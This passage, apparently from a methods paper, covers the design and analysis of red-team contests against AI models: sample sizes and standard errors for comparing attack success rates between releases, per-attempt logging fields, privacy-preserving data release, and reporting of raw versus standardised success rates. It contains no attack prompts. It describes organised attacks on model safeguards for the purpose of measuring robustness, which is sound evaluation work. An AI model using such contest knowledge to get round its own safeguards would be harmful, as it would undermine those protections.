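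Each retained model would receive 2,000 assigned attempts and each new one 1,200. With success rates around 3%, the estimated gap between a new release and a retained model would have a standard error of about 0.21 if attempts were independent, or about 0.30 if one person's attempts on the same target model had a correlation of 0.05. Having to estimate attackers' skills would increase both somewhat. The contest could therefore detect a gap of 1 but would often miss one of 0.5, the difference between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. Halving the standard error would take about 800 attackers, which is realistic for a large public contest but not for a paid team of experts.

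The organiser should log every attempt, including those that the attacker never submits for judging. Each row needs:

- a pseudonymous attacker identifier that stays the same in later rounds;
- the exact version of the target model, with its prompt, settings and safeguards;
- the goal, the time and the attempt number;
- whether the organiser assigned the target model or the attacker chose it;
- the result, and the version of the judge that decided it.

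Existing formats for benchmark data could hold much of this, and a red-team version would mainly need to add information about the attacker. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) presents OpenEval, an archive of over 10.7 million responses from 444 AI models that records each model's input and configuration. *Every Eval Ever* (2026) describes another shared repository and fits a Rasch model to results from it.

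Joint estimation uses only the identifiers, conditions and results, so an organiser can publish a log of those and keep the text of the attacks and replies private. The organiser could give trusted researchers access to the replies to check the judge. Even if the identifiers are pseudonyms, a public leaderboard with each entrant's total could reveal who is behind them. Replacing exact times with dates and grouping entrants who made very few attempts would reduce that risk with little effect on the analysis.

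For each target model, the report should give the raw ASR with its numerator and denominator, and the standardised ASR with its interval and a description of the reference pool. It should also give the change in attacker skill that each anchor implies, so readers can see whether the anchors agree. If the raw and standardised ASRs rank two releases differently, the organiser should publish each attacker group's success rate on each release. Readers can then check whether the reversal comes from the mix of attackers or from the fitted equation.
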